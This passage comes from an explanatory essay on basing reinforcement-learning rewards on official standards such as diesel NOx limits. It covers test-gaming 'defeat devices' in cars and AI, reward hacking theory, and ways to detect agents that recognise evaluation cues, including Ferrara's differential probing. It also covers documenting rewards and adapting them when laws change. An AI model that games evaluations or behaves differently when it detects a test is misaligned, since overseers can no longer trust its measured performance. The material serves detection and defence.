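Ferrara proposes a definition of a defeat device in AI that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. It compares a model's behaviour in two settings, evaluation and deployment, and has three conditions. With $c$ for some measurable property of the input, $M$ for the model's output and $\varphi$ for the score that the test officially awards, they are:

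1. *Discriminator.* The property is more common in one setting than in the other: $P_{\text{eval}}(c) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(c)$.
2. *Concealed switch.* The model behaves differently when the property is present, $M(\cdot \mid c = 1) \neq M(\cdot \mid c = 0)$, and neither the model nor its operators declare this.
3. *Favourable gap.* The model scores better in evaluation than in deployment: $\mathbb{E}_{\text{eval}}[\varphi] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{deploy}}[\varphi] \geq \Delta > 0$.

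Volkswagen's software clearly gamed emissions tests, because it secretly lowered NOx when it detected signs of a test. A chatbot that refuses a request because it looks like a safety test is not gaming the test if it openly gives that as the reason.

A hybrid agent that overfitted to one cycle is harder to classify, because it seems to fit both a case Ferrara excludes and one he includes. He excludes "incidental distribution shift", in which a model does worse on unfamiliar inputs, because no property of the input triggers the change. He includes language models that score well on a benchmark because its questions were in their training data, and treats the memorised questions as an implicit discriminator. An agent that has driven one cycle hundreds of times has in effect memorised it too. Whether it does unusually well on that cycle or unusually badly on all others is largely a matter of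 how we describe the same results.

The formal conditions don't resolve this, because they are too easy to meet. Any two different settings differ in some property, so a discriminator always exists. Any controller that responds to its inputs will behave differently when a relevant input changes. Hardly anyone lists every such response of a neural network, so most of them count as undeclared. The only condition left to meet is the gap. Read literally, the definition would cover an engine that wasn't designed to cheat but emits more NOx when towing a caravan uphill, if the test includes no hills or caravans and nobody had declared how the controller responds to load.

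A stricter version would require the behaviour to change when only the cue changes and everything that matters to the task stays the same. Volkswagen's cars could emit different amounts at the same speed, load and temperature, depending on where the car had been and how far the steering wheel had turned. An overfitted agent in the same state would act the same way on a test track and a road, so it would not count as having a defeat device. Ferrara's own detection method also works by varying possible triggers.

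People would still have to agree on what matters to the task. Carmakers, for example, have argued in court for years that cold air justifies recirculating less exhaust.

The distinction may not protect a manufacturer, because an overfitted controller could fall outside Ferrara's definition and still be illegal. A design can meet the legal definitions without recognising the test.

### What the theory of hackable rewards implies for a standard

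A better standard might seem to be the way out, since an agent can't game a measure that matches what people want. Joar Skalse and colleagues (2022) examined how close the match has to be in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy *hackable* with respect to the true reward if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

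where $J$ is the expected return. In words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ improves the measured reward and makes the real outcome worse. Suppose the real harm from an exhaust is its NOx plus its ammonia, in grams, while the reward penalises only NOx. Spraying more urea might reduce NOx from 1.5 to 1.4 grams and raise ammonia from 0.1 to 0.3. The reward improves, but the harm rises from 1.6 to 1.7.

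They prove that when the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning any rule that assigns probabilities to actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rates every policy the same. This is because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as the weights. If two sets of weights differ in any way that affects the ranking, some small shift in the agent's behaviour raises one sum and lowers the other.

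No emissions limit or safety test captures everything people care about, so an agent can in principle game any official standard used as its reward, however carefully the standard is drafted. Designers therefore have reason to doubt any claim that a metric is impossible to game.

But the theorem only shows that a harmful switch exists somewhere among all possible policies, not how much harm it does or whether training will find it. A standard that omits one trivial pollutant and a standard that measures nothing useful are both hackable by this definition, although an agent that maximises the first might be nearly as good as one trained on the true reward. The result is no reason to replace a well-made standard with a home-made metric, which is hackable too.

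Restricting an agent to slight corrections of an existing engine map reduces the damage it can do, but its reward can still be hackable, because the proof applies to any set of policies that leaves room for small adjustments in every direction. Unhackable proxies do exist when the list of policies is finite. If the agent may only choose among five engine calibrations, engineers can measure the NOx, soot, ammonia and fuel consumption of all five and check whether a better official score ever goes with a worse car.

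## Checking that the agent meets the standard outside the test

An agent that scores well on an official test may have learned to meet the standard everywhere or only during that test. The score is the same either way, so the agent also has to be run under other conditions. The checks below start with the official test and move towards ordinary use, and each can catch failures that the earlier ones miss. The designer should freeze the agent before starting, because the results apply only to the version tested.

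### Run the official test in full

The first check follows the complete test protocol, including the official starting temperature, averaging period and calculation. If the agent will control hardware, the test should use that hardware. The test reveals both simulator errors and an agent that never learned the task. If the simulated figure was 70 milligrams of NOx per kilometre and the laboratory measures 95, the designer should compare the simulator with the real engine before changing the reward. Several runs are necessary because a single good result may be luck.

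The official test misses whatever happens outside its own conditions, and its result is useless if people get a different version from the one tested. In April 2025, as Ferrara recounts, Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick chatbot to LMArena, a public leaderboard of language models. That version briefly ranked second, but Meta released a different one to the public. A reviewer can catch such a mismatch by comparing the digital fingerprints of the tested and released files.

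### Change the cycle, the temperature, the load and the start

A *held-out test* uses conditions that were not used in training or in choosing the final agent. For an engine controller, these could include another country's test cycle, air at −5 °C or 35 °C, a heavy trailer, or a start with a half-warm engine. Some tests should also last much longer than the official one, because a short test would have missed the Fiat timer described earlier.

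Changing one condition at a time at first makes the cause of a bad result easier to find. Testers should then try combinations, because a cold start on a steep hill may give a worse result than they would expect from testing each condition separately.

Held-out tests reveal when an agent has fitted one driving cycle too closely, but the hybrid truck experiments showed that one new cycle is not enough. These tests still miss conditions that nobody thought to include. They also miss an agent that recognises something common to all the tests, such as the vehicle being on rollers.

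### Small changes should have small effects

The designer also has to decide how much worse a held-out result may be before it counts as a failure. Research on *software doping* offers one way to do this. The term refers to software with hidden functions that serve the manufacturer against the interests of users or society. Biewer, D'Argenio and Hermanns (2019), in *Doping Tests for Cyber-Physical Systems*, developed a test for it that requires no access to the program. For a car with one official cycle, their condition amounts to this:

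$$\text{if } |v'(t) - v(t)| \le \kappa_i \text{ at every second } t, \quad \text{then } |E(v') - E(v)| \le \kappa_o$$

Here $v$ is the official speed profile, $v'$ is an altered one, and $E$ is the NOx per kilometre over the whole drive. The tolerance $\kappa_i$ limits how much $v'$ may differ from $v$, and $\kappa_o$ limits how much the emissions may then change.

Suppose a car emits 60 milligrams per kilometre on the official cycle, and the tolerances are 15 km/h for speed and 40 milligrams per kilometre for emissions. To meet the condition, the car must emit between 20 and 100 milligrams per kilometre on every drive that stays within 15 km/h of the official speed. The condition doesn't include the legal limit, so a car that emits 300 milligrams per kilometre on every drive would satisfy it. The condition can therefore supplement the official test but not replace it.

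Biewer and colleagues tried this on a Nissan NV200 Evalia, a diesel approved under Euro 6. They put it on rollers and drove the old European cycle and two variants, with tolerances of 15 km/h and 180 milligrams:

| Drive | NOx (mg/km) | CO2 (g/km) |
|---|---|---|
| Official cycle | 180 | 189 |
| Harder acceleration at four points | 204 | 186 |
| Speed wavering by up to 5 km/h | 584 | 182 |

The harder acceleration added 24 milligrams of NOx, well within the tolerance, but the wavering speed added 404 milligrams and exceeded it. The car emitted slightly less CO2 on the drive with the wavering speed, so higher fuel consumption doesn't explain the extra NOx.

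This result is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the car had a defeat device. A 5 km/h waver that repeats about every 13 seconds can change the car's acceleration by as much as 0.7 metres per second squared, which is a lot on such a gentle cycle. The change counts as small under the condition because the condition compares only speeds. A designer could also set a tolerance for acceleration. The car also far exceeded its legal limit of 80 on the official cycle, which the researchers attributed to missing calibration and the lack of a manufacturer's usual optimisation.

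Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a pass covers only the drives that somebody tried. In *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) therefore had a computer search for the worst drive within the speed tolerance. The search takes hundreds of attempts, too many for a real car, so they predicted NOx from recordings of road trips. For each second of a proposed drive, they averaged the NOx recorded at a similar speed and acceleration.

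They applied this to two Audi A6 diesels. For a 2020 model, they predicted 86 milligrams on the official cycle and found a nearby drive with a predicted 182, which exceeded their tolerance of 88. For its 2021 successor, they predicted 9 milligrams, and the worst drive from 100 searches reached only 11. They did not drive these cycles in the real cars, which they left to future work. Their predictor also used only speed and acceleration as inputs, so it would have missed a switch like Volkswagen's.

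The search is much easier for an agent that runs in a simulator, where a designer can try thousands of cycles, temperatures and loads overnight. Some of the worst cases will come from faults in the simulator, so the designer should repeat a few of them on real hardware. The tolerance can also grow with the size of the change, as the 2023 paper allows. At 4 milligrams for each km/h, for example, a change of 2 km/h could add up to 8 milligrams, and one of 15 km/h up to 60.

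### Remove the cues that identify the test

An agent can pass every laboratory variant and still behave differently on the road if it can tell the laboratory from the road. Software that detects tests also exists outside cars. Kovařík and colleagues mention smartphones that boost their performance when they run common benchmarks.

The simplest precaution is to withhold inputs that the agent doesn't need, such as the steering angle or the time since the engine started. They should be withheld before training so that the agent never learns to use them. This precaution is incomplete because other inputs may contain the same information. For example, the hybrid agents that trained on one cycle could use the battery level to estimate how far they had driven.

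Ferrara proposes a way to find out which cue a system responds to, called Trigger-Axis-Aware Differential Probing. The tester keeps the task the same, varies one kind of suspected cue and measures how much the behaviour changes, then does the same for the next kind. The method is meant for language models and covers five kinds of cue:

- the wording and format of the prompt
- technical information around it, such as the system prompt
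- who appears to be asking
- how closely the questions resemble a known test set
- signs that someone is monitoring the model

A model without a defeat device should behave much the same whichever cue varies. If its behaviour changes a lot for one kind of cue and hardly at all for the others, it probably depends on that cue.

The same idea works for an engine. In this invented example, the speed, load and temperature are the same in every run:

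| Cue changed | NOx (mg/km) |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| Steering wheel moves | 71 |
| Clock starts at 20 minutes | 69 |
| All four wheels turn, instead of two | 165 |

On some test rollers, only the driven wheels turn, so this agent has probably learned to associate two stationary wheels with the official test. Its designer should remove individual wheel speeds from the agent's inputs and retrain it.

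Probing misses any cue that the tester didn't list. It can also fail if several cues are each enough to trigger the test behaviour, because removing one leaves the others in place. The tester should therefore add a run with all the suspected cues removed at once. The cues must also be irrelevant to the task. A large response to cold air, for example, might be a sign of cheating or just an effect of temperature on the chemistry.

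Ferrara published the method in May 2026 as a research proposal and reported no trial of it, but similar, simpler experiments exist. Ferrara cites work by Chaudhary (2026), in which contexts designed to make models aware of evaluation lowered some models' benchmark scores by up to 94 percentage points. Because the contexts were built to have this effect, the result shows how strongly context can affect a score, but not how often models game ordinary tests.

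### Compare the official result with ordinary operation

The next check is to measure the agent in ordinary use over weeks or months and compare the results with the official figure. This covers conditions that nobody thought to test and changes that appear late. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing. A later firmware update made the printers reject those cartridges, but only several months after it was installed.

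European diesels show how much a mandatory road test can achieve. Europe added its road test in 2017 without changing the laboratory NOx limit. For *On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon* (2025), Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues followed cars on Slovenian roads and sampled their exhaust, usually for about 90 seconds each. The last diesels approved without a road test emitted a median of 7.12 grams of NOx per kilogram of fuel, and the newest diesels emitted 0.9, which the researchers report as an 86% reduction.

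Tighter limits had achieved much less before then. The median for all diesel cars in the Slovenian campaigns fell only from 15.43 grams in 2011 to 12.55 grams in 2017.

The Slovenian samples were small, with 256 vehicles of all kinds in 2023, but a much larger dataset supports the same conclusion. In *Detected or not?*, Yang, Rushton and Tate analysed 359,502 roadside measurements from several European countries. They found that the newest diesels in good working order emitted too little NOx for a common type of roadside instrument to measure reliably. They worked out the instrument's limit from its readings of electric cars, which emit no NOx, so any variation in those readings is due to chance.

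GreenFleet's *Majority of post-RDE Euro 6 cars still over-emitting, tests show* reports measurements taken in Edinburgh and Glasgow in October 2021. Most diesels built under the road-test rules still emitted too much, despite large improvements. The lenient conformity factor that applied to the first of these models may partly explain this.

The road test also coincided with lawsuits against carmakers, a new laboratory cycle and improvements in catalysts. But the limit stayed the same, so a stricter limit can't explain the reduction, and the new way of checking compliance is the most likely main cause. The road test did little about cars already sold. ICCT's *10 years after Dieselgate* (2025) estimates that 16 million vehicles with suspicious emissions are still on the road in Europe and the United Kingdom.

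Fuel consumption has gone differently. New cars in the European Union have had to carry a meter that records their lifetime fuel use since 2021. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, analysed the European Environment Agency's data from about 8 million of these cars. The table shows how far their CO2 emissions on the road exceeded the official figure:

| Year of registration | Combustion cars, including ordinary hybrids | Plug-in hybrids |
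|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

A gap of 401% means that the average plug-in hybrid emitted about five times its official figure. The gap seems to be growing. In *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, T&E, a group that campaigns for cleaner transport, cites the agency's figures for cars registered in 2024, which emitted 145 grams per kilometre on the road and 24 in the official test.

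Plug-in hybrids can produce this gap without detecting a test, mainly because the official calculation assumes drivers use the battery for far more of their distance than they really do. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. If the calculation assumes 80% electric driving, the official figure is 30 grams. If owners drive only 20% of their distance on the battery, the real figure is 120 grams, four times as high, even though the laboratory measured everything correctly. A comparison with ordinary use can therefore reveal a gap without revealing its cause, which somebody still has to investigate.

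The different outcomes for NOx and CO2 also suggest that measurement alone changes little. A manufacturer can't sell a new diesel model that fails the NOx road test. But its CO2 targets still depend only on official figures, and the European Commission has not yet corrected for the gap between those figures and real emissions. Díaz and colleagues estimate that between 2018 and 2023, the official CO2 emissions of new cars with combustion engines fell by 16%, while their real emissions fell by 1%.

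Part of the difference is technical, because a catalyst works no matter who is driving, but a manufacturer can't make owners charge their cars. Even so, a team that monitors an agent in use should decide beforehand how large a gap between test results and results in use will lead it to withdraw or retrain the agent.

### Measure what the reward leaves out

An agent can meet the standard in every condition and still cause harm that the standard doesn't cover. For an engine, the designer should at least measure ammonia, particulates, fuel consumption and wear, and compare them with the levels under the controller the agent replaces. For a chatbot, the measurements would include how often it refuses harmless requests.

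The designer should take these measurements in the held-out tests too, because a side effect may appear only there. An agent that sprays too much urea when the exhaust is cold might release little ammonia on the official cycle. This check reveals harm that the agent has shifted to something the reward doesn't count, but only if someone has thought to measure it.

### Have someone independent repeat the tests

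The team that built an agent has reasons to stop testing once the results look good. The team may also repeat its own mistakes, for example by using the same faulty sensor in training and testing. An outside tester can catch both problems by choosing the test conditions and obtaining the agent the way customers do. The West Virginia researchers did this with ordinary diesel cars. According to the European Commission, EU law similarly requires national authorities to verify official CO2 figures by testing cars already in use.

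An independent tester does not help if they rely on the team's simulator or run only the tests the team chose. For example, many laboratories could have repeated the official test on Volkswagen's cars and found nothing wrong.

### A worked decision

The following figures are invented, apart from the European limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre. A diesel agent has these average results:

| Test | NOx (mg/km) |
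|---|---|
| Official cycle, starting at 23 °C | 70 |
| Mild variants of the cycle, same temperature | 78 |
| Cold starts at −5 °C | 190 |

Before testing, the team decided that mild variants could add at most 20 milligrams to the official result. The variants added 8, so there is no sign that the agent depends on the exact cycle. But the result of 78 milligrams is uncomfortably close to the limit of 80. If results vary between drives with a standard deviation of 4 milligrams, about three in ten of the mild drives will exceed the limit.

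The agent clearly fails on cold starts. Even with the European road test's cold-weather divisor of 1.6, the result is 119 milligrams. The yearly average is also too high, at 89 milligrams, if a tenth of all driving follows a cold start. It stays below 80 only if cold starts account for less than about 2% of driving.

The team should therefore not accept the agent for general use. It could accept the agent for warm weather and switch to the old controller below 10 °C, if the old controller is cleaner there. That combination would need its own tests, especially around 10 °C, where control switches. If the old controller were dirtier in the cold, the switch might be an illegal defeat device.

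Before retraining, the team has to find out why the cold starts went wrong. It can run the old controller through the same tests. If the old controller also emits about 190, the catalyst is probably too cold to work, and retraining may not help much. If it emits 90, the problem is the agent. The team can also feed the agent a false reading of −5 °C while the engine and the air stay warm. If emissions jump from 70 to 150, much of the problem comes from how the agent responds to the reading, which training can change.

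If the agent is at fault, the team should train it at many temperatures, with the same penalty for NOx at all of them, and make sure that it can observe the catalyst's temperature. If the team adds only starts at −5 °C, the agent may learn just that case. It would be encouraging if the retrained agent scored 72 on the official cycle, 74 on the mild variants and 79 on the cold starts. But the cold-start test has now influenced the training, so the team needs a new one, such as a start at −12 °C followed by a long climb. A score of 85 on the new test would suggest that the agent has mostly learned to handle cold weather but still needs work, while 170 would suggest that it had learned to pass the old test.

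### When the held-out test becomes part of the target

Any test loses some of its value as evidence once a team uses it to choose or retrain agents, even if the agents never train on it directly. Picking the best of many results tends to select a lucky one, just as searching many engine settings tends to select one that benefits from simulator errors. If 20 agents all average 80 milligrams and single results vary with a standard deviation of 4, the lowest result will be about 73, but the agent that produced it will probably score about 80 in the next test.

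The same thing can happen across a whole industry. Europe's new laboratory test was meant to reduce the gap between official and real CO2 emissions, and at first it did. But in ICCT's earlier studies of records from drivers in Germany, the gap for cars approved under the new test grew from about 8% in 2018 to 14% in 2022. In the latest report, the gap in the same kind of records is smaller, at 11–12%, but also growing. Changes in how people drive may be partly responsible, though the gap also grew under the old test as manufacturers learned to exploit it. Ferrara describes a similar process in AI, where developers keep improving their models against the same published benchmarks.

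A team can keep its evidence reliable by dividing its held-out tests into development tests and final tests. It can use the development tests as often as it likes to compare agents and find faults. The final tests stay sealed until the team has chosen an agent, and ideally somebody outside the team holds them. If the agent fails them and the team retrains it, they become development tests and the team needs new final tests. A log of every use lets a reviewer see how many attempts came before the reported result.

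Random tests stay useful for longer than a fixed list. Once the agent is frozen, an outside tester can draw new speeds, temperatures, loads and starting times from a wide range. Road tests already vary somewhat because traffic and weather differ each time.

Training an agent on a development test is good practice for the agent if the test resembles real use. When carmakers designed their engines to pass the European road test, NOx emissions fell because the test was close enough to ordinary driving. But once the agent has trained on a test, the team can no longer count that test as independent evidence that the agent meets the standard.

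This is less reassuring for language models, because training on many different tests may teach them what graders reward. A sealed test doesn't solve that problem if the model can distinguish it from ordinary use. The team then depends more on monitoring ordinary use, and can start with few users to limit the harm from a failure.

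## Recording the choice and updating the reward when the standard changes

A trained policy doesn't record which standard its reward was based on. If the engineers who chose a NOx limit leave the company, their successors may not know which edition of the law it came from, or whether that edition still applies. They need a written record of the limit's source and a plan for what to do when the limit changes.

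### The Reward Reports template

The documentation template by Gilbert and colleagues, called a Reward Report, has six sections that cover everything from contact details to maintenance. For a reward based on an official standard, these entries matter most:

- **Performance metrics:** each quantity in the reward, why the designer chose it and where the criteria came from.
- **Oversight metrics:** why the designer left them out of the reward and why they still need watching.
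- **Known failure modes:** earlier cases of reward hacking in the same field, and how this system avoids them.
- **Measurement details:** how the designer measures each quantity, when the measurement is valid and what could bias it.
- **Performance standards:** the standards the system has to meet, their origin and how someone verifies compliance.
- **Update triggers:** events that force a review ahead of schedule.
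- **Changelog:** each change, with its date and reason.

Listing performance metrics and performance standards separately is useful because a reviewer can then see whether the same official test appears in both lists. If it does, the agent trained on the test it later passed, so the pass is weak evidence.

Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference between their template and a *model card*, a short document that describes a trained model at one point in time. But the template has no entry for the edition of a standard or for departures from its test protocol. A designer who borrows from a standard should add both.

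### An imagined traffic controller

The appendix applies the template to a hypothetical system on a motorway in Oakland, California. The system advises connected self-driving cars on lanes and acceleration, to smooth out stop-and-go traffic near an exit. The state's transport department, Caltrans, runs it. In slightly simplified notation, the reward at each step is

$$r = 25 - |25 - v| - 0.1 \sum_i \max(0,\; 1 - h_i)$$

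where $v$ is the speed of the traffic in metres per second and $h_i$ is the gap in seconds between car $i$ and the vehicle ahead. A car that follows half a second behind another loses 0.05 points per step, the same as slowing the traffic by 0.05 metres per second. Tailgating therefore costs the agent very little.

The entry explains what each term does but gives no source for the target speed, the one-second gap or the weight of 0.1. Another entry says only that stakeholders agreed on the parameters. California's driver handbook recommends a three-second gap. Automated cars may be able to follow more closely than people, but the designer should have to justify this in the report. The example also lists oversight metrics, such as the number of vehicles leaving the road per hour, without explaining why the reward omits them.

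In the changelog, officials learn in April 2021, three months after the imagined launch, that the controller is holding back diesel vehicles. They add diesel traffic to the oversight metrics but leave the reward alone because nobody has complained. In May they note that far fewer diesels are using the exit, and change nothing. In June residents of a neighbouring city complain about noise and air pollution from diesels that now drive through their streets. Officials use the changelog to trace the problem to the controller.

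The record helped them find the cause, but it did not prevent the harm, because nobody had set a threshold for the new metric. If the April entry had required a review after a 20% fall in diesel traffic, the officials might have had to act in May.

The example's update triggers include a new ordinance or statute that changes the design assumptions. Any reward based on a standard needs this trigger and a named person who checks for new laws.

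### Little use outside the original group

Gilbert and colleagues also wrote reports for Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, the film recommender MovieLens and DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero. They held a workshop in June 2022, hoping to produce many more. Nathan Lambert, one of the template's creators, invites the public to contribute reports in his Hugging Face course chapter, *Brief introduction to RL documentation*. Later research such as *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) cites the template, but completed reports by outsiders are hard to find.

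Model cards are much more widely used than Reward Reports. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) attributes their popularity to their adoption by Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A Reward Report also takes more work, because someone has to keep updating it, and companies may not want to publish their rewards. The BlenderBot report left out how often Meta would retrain the chatbot, because Meta had not made that public.

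The MovieLens report shows that a changelog can omit a change to the reward. The report gives the weights, 0.9 for a film's predicted rating and 0.1 for its recent popularity, and justifies them with evidence that the mixture pleased users. Popularity did not count before version 4.0, but the changelog entry for that version describes the new interface and film posters without mentioning the new reward.

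One of the template's creators has criticised it too. In *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) say the template cannot track a system's performance on key metrics over time. They also warn that environmental impact statements, which American agencies have written since the 1970s, often ended up justifying projects instead of holding anyone to account. They suggest using standardised measurements and user complaints to update the documentation regularly. Such updates should be easier for a car than for a chatbot, since Euro 7 requires cars to monitor their own emissions.

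Software can also keep the record and the reward together. *Reward Engine* (2026), which concerns AI agents that use software tools, stores each version of a reward with the version it replaced, the criteria that changed and the origin of every criterion. Each criterion must also have at least one test. An engine team could do much the same with ordinary version control by rejecting any change to a weight that doesn't also update the record.

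### A specimen entry for a diesel controller

This entry describes an invented controller that sets fuel injection in a diesel car:

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Source and edition | Regulation (EU) 2024/1257 (Euro 7), NOx limit for diesel cars, 80 mg/km. Text checked on 1 December 2026. |
| Quantity rewarded | Grams of fuel burned and grams of NOx at the tailpipe, less of each being better. Particulates have their own constraint and entry. |
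| Departures from the protocol | Simulated car. Random drives as well as the official cycle. Starts between −15 and 35 °C. Training limit of 65 mg/km, to allow for simulator error and variation between tests. |
| Weight and reason | 9 g of fuel per gram of NOx, from the project's own estimate of harm to health. A constraint raises this if the agent would otherwise exceed the training limit. |
| Oversight metrics | Ammonia, left out because the agent doesn't control the urea spray. Filter wear, left out because the simulator can't predict it. |
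| Known failures | Volkswagen's software recognised tests by time, distance and steering angle. This agent receives none of these. |
| Performance standard | Official laboratory and road tests, run by an outside laboratory. |
| Events that force a review | Any change to the limit or test. A court ruling on defeat devices. A new catalyst or NOx sensor. Average NOx above 80 mg/km over a month of ordinary driving. |
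| Changelog | Version 1.0, 1 December 2026: first release. |

The entry keeps the regulator's number, 80, separate from the project's own number, 9. If the European Union changes its limit, the team will know that its estimate of harm does not have to change as well.

### How standards have changed

Sometimes the test changes while the limit stays the same. Regulation (EU) 2017/1151 replaced Europe's old laboratory cycle with the WLTC, from September 2017 for newly approved cars and a year later for all new cars. The limit for diesel cars stayed at 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, which allowed 0.88 grams in total over the old cycle and allows 1.86 grams over the longer new one. If a cold engine emits 0.6 grams before the catalyst warms up, it uses 68% of the old allowance but only 32% of the new one. An agent trained on the old cycle would also never have driven faster than 120 km/h.

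The record needs more than one date because a standard can enter into force long before it applies. According to EU Monitor, a site that follows European legislation, lawmakers signed the Euro 7 regulation on 24 April 2024 and it entered into force on 28 May 2024. But it did not apply to new types of cars and vans until 29 November 2026, so a designer who updated the reward when the regulation entered into force would have done so two and a half years early. The European Parliament gives later dates for buses and lorries, starting with new types in May 2028.

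North American grid regulators replaced the measure itself, changing from CPS2 to BAAL. The version history in NERC's standard shows that its board adopted a version with this change in December 2012 and the current version, BAL-001-2, in August 2013. The US regulator, FERC, approved BAL-001-2 on 16 April 2015 in *Order No. 810* (2015), which took effect on 22 June. The British Columbia Utilities Commission put the standard into effect in its province in July 2016.

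CPS2's limit was fixed, but BAAL's moves with the grid's frequency. To adapt a CPS2 reward to the new rule, the designer would have needed a new formula, not just a new weight, and an agent that could observe the frequency.

A standard can also be repealed. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), published on 18 February, repealed all federal greenhouse-gas standards for road vehicles and their engines. It also withdrew the basis for those standards, the agency's 2009 finding that these gases endanger the public. J. J. Keller's *EPA reverses Endangerment Finding, scraps GHG emission standards for vehicles* (2026) explains that the repeal took effect on 20 April and that manufacturers no longer have to measure or report these emissions to the federal government. NOx limits and the separate fuel-economy standards remain, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's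 *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding*.

Seventeen health and environmental groups sued on the day of publication. On 5 October, a federal appeals court refused to suspend the repeal while it considers the case (Climate Litigation Database, *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, 2026). The standards could still return if the court finds the repeal unlawful. Carmakers had opposed a suspension, warning that they might have to restrict sales of combustion vehicles to comply (Guillén, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*, 2026).

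### Whether to follow the change

A manufacturer has to meet a tighter limit for every product the limit covers. A looser limit or a repeal leaves a choice, because it allows more pollution but doesn't require it. The reward's designer can follow the change, keep the old value and state why, or set a new value from the evidence of harm.

The choice can make a large difference, as the invented engine from earlier shows. Its extra fuel is $36/x$ grams for $x$ grams of NOx per test. The table compares a reward that relies only on the legal limit with one that also includes the specimen's penalty of 9 grams of fuel per gram of NOx. It ignores safety margins and assumes that the team retrains the agent after each change:

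| Legal limit (mg/km) | NOx with the limit only (mg/km) | NOx with the limit and penalty (mg/km) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Tightened to 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Loosened to 120 | 120 | 86 |
| Repealed | 258 | 86 |

Without the penalty, the agent emits as much NOx as the law allows, and a repeal more than triples its emissions. The penalty limits the increase to 6 milligrams, because a repeal doesn't change the harm from a gram of NOx.

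To decide whether the evidence has changed, the designer should find out why the regulator acted. If new studies found a pollutant less harmful than people had thought, the designer should probably reduce its weight. The basis for the American repeal is legal, not scientific, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EPA finalizes landmark rescission of 2009 GHG endangerment finding for motor vehicles*. The EPA concluded that the Clean Air Act does not authorise it to regulate vehicles to address climate change.

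The repeal also relied on modelling to conclude that regulating vehicles' greenhouse gases would be futile, and opponents have asked the agency to take comments on that modelling. But the modelling concerns the total effect of regulating American vehicles. A designer weighing CO2 against other quantities needs an estimate of the damage per tonne, which neither argument provides.

A designer may have good reason to keep the old value without reopening the evidence, for example because the product is also sold in a country that still has the old limit, or because a court may soon restore it. The record should then describe the value as the project's own choice and give the date on which the law stopped requiring it. The designer should also consider what customers will pay for fuel, since keeping a strict NOx limit makes them buy more, while keeping a CO2 target for a petrol car usually means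 they buy less.

Dropping a CO2 term may hardly matter if the reward already includes fuel, since an engine's CO2 emissions are almost proportional to the fuel it burns. The designer only has to add the dropped term's weight to the fuel term's weight. Otherwise, the agent will accept more fuel use in exchange for less NOx.

### Retraining and recertification

A controller already in a car does not adjust when the law changes. The reward exists only during training, and the manufacturer installs a neural network or, in the Aachen diesel project, a table of air targets. Neither contains an entry for the legal limit that an engineer could edit.

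An agent trained with many different allowances can work to a new limit within the range it trained on. A controller that keeps learning while in use will adapt after someone edits its reward, but it then runs a policy that nobody has tested.

Changing only the limit in the code before retraining may not be enough, because a stricter limit also needs a steeper penalty. On the invented engine, a threshold slope of 11 holds the agent at 80 milligrams per kilometre. If an engineer replaces 80 with 40 and retrains without changing the slope, emissions fall only to 78. To reach 40, the slope has to be about 42. The simulator may also need work, since a stricter limit can push the engine into conditions where nobody has checked the simulator's accuracy.

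Retraining also takes time. The Aachen project's driving and computation would take about 17 days if run without a break. Starting from the old policy can be faster, but the agent may keep behavior that suited the old standard.

The team then has to repeat all its tests, including those for parts of the standard that stayed the same. Retraining can alter every weight in a network, so a change meant to reduce NOx on cold mornings might increase soot on motorways. By contrast, an engineer who edits one function by hand can often show that the rest of the program is unaffected.

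The next step is approval. In the European Union, a manufacturer must tell the approval authority about any change to the details recorded in a vehicle's approval. The authority decides whether to amend the approval, and can require new tests or a new approval. UN Regulation No 156 also requires carmakers to assess whether a software update affects an approved system. In the United States, a certificate lasts for at most one model year, so the manufacturer has a regular opportunity to introduce a retrained controller.

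Euro 7 gave manufacturers 31 months between signature and the first deadline for cars, while the American repeal took effect two months after publication. A team can start work when lawmakers adopt a change, and archive the old reward, simulator and trained agent in case a court reverses the change.

Cars already on the road normally have to keep meeting the standard under which they were approved, so a manufacturer can't assume that a looser limit for new models allows it to send older cars an update that raises their emissions. The American repeal is unusual because it applies back to model year 2012. Even under the repeal, an update that saves fuel by emitting more NOx could be illegal, because the NOx limits remain in force.
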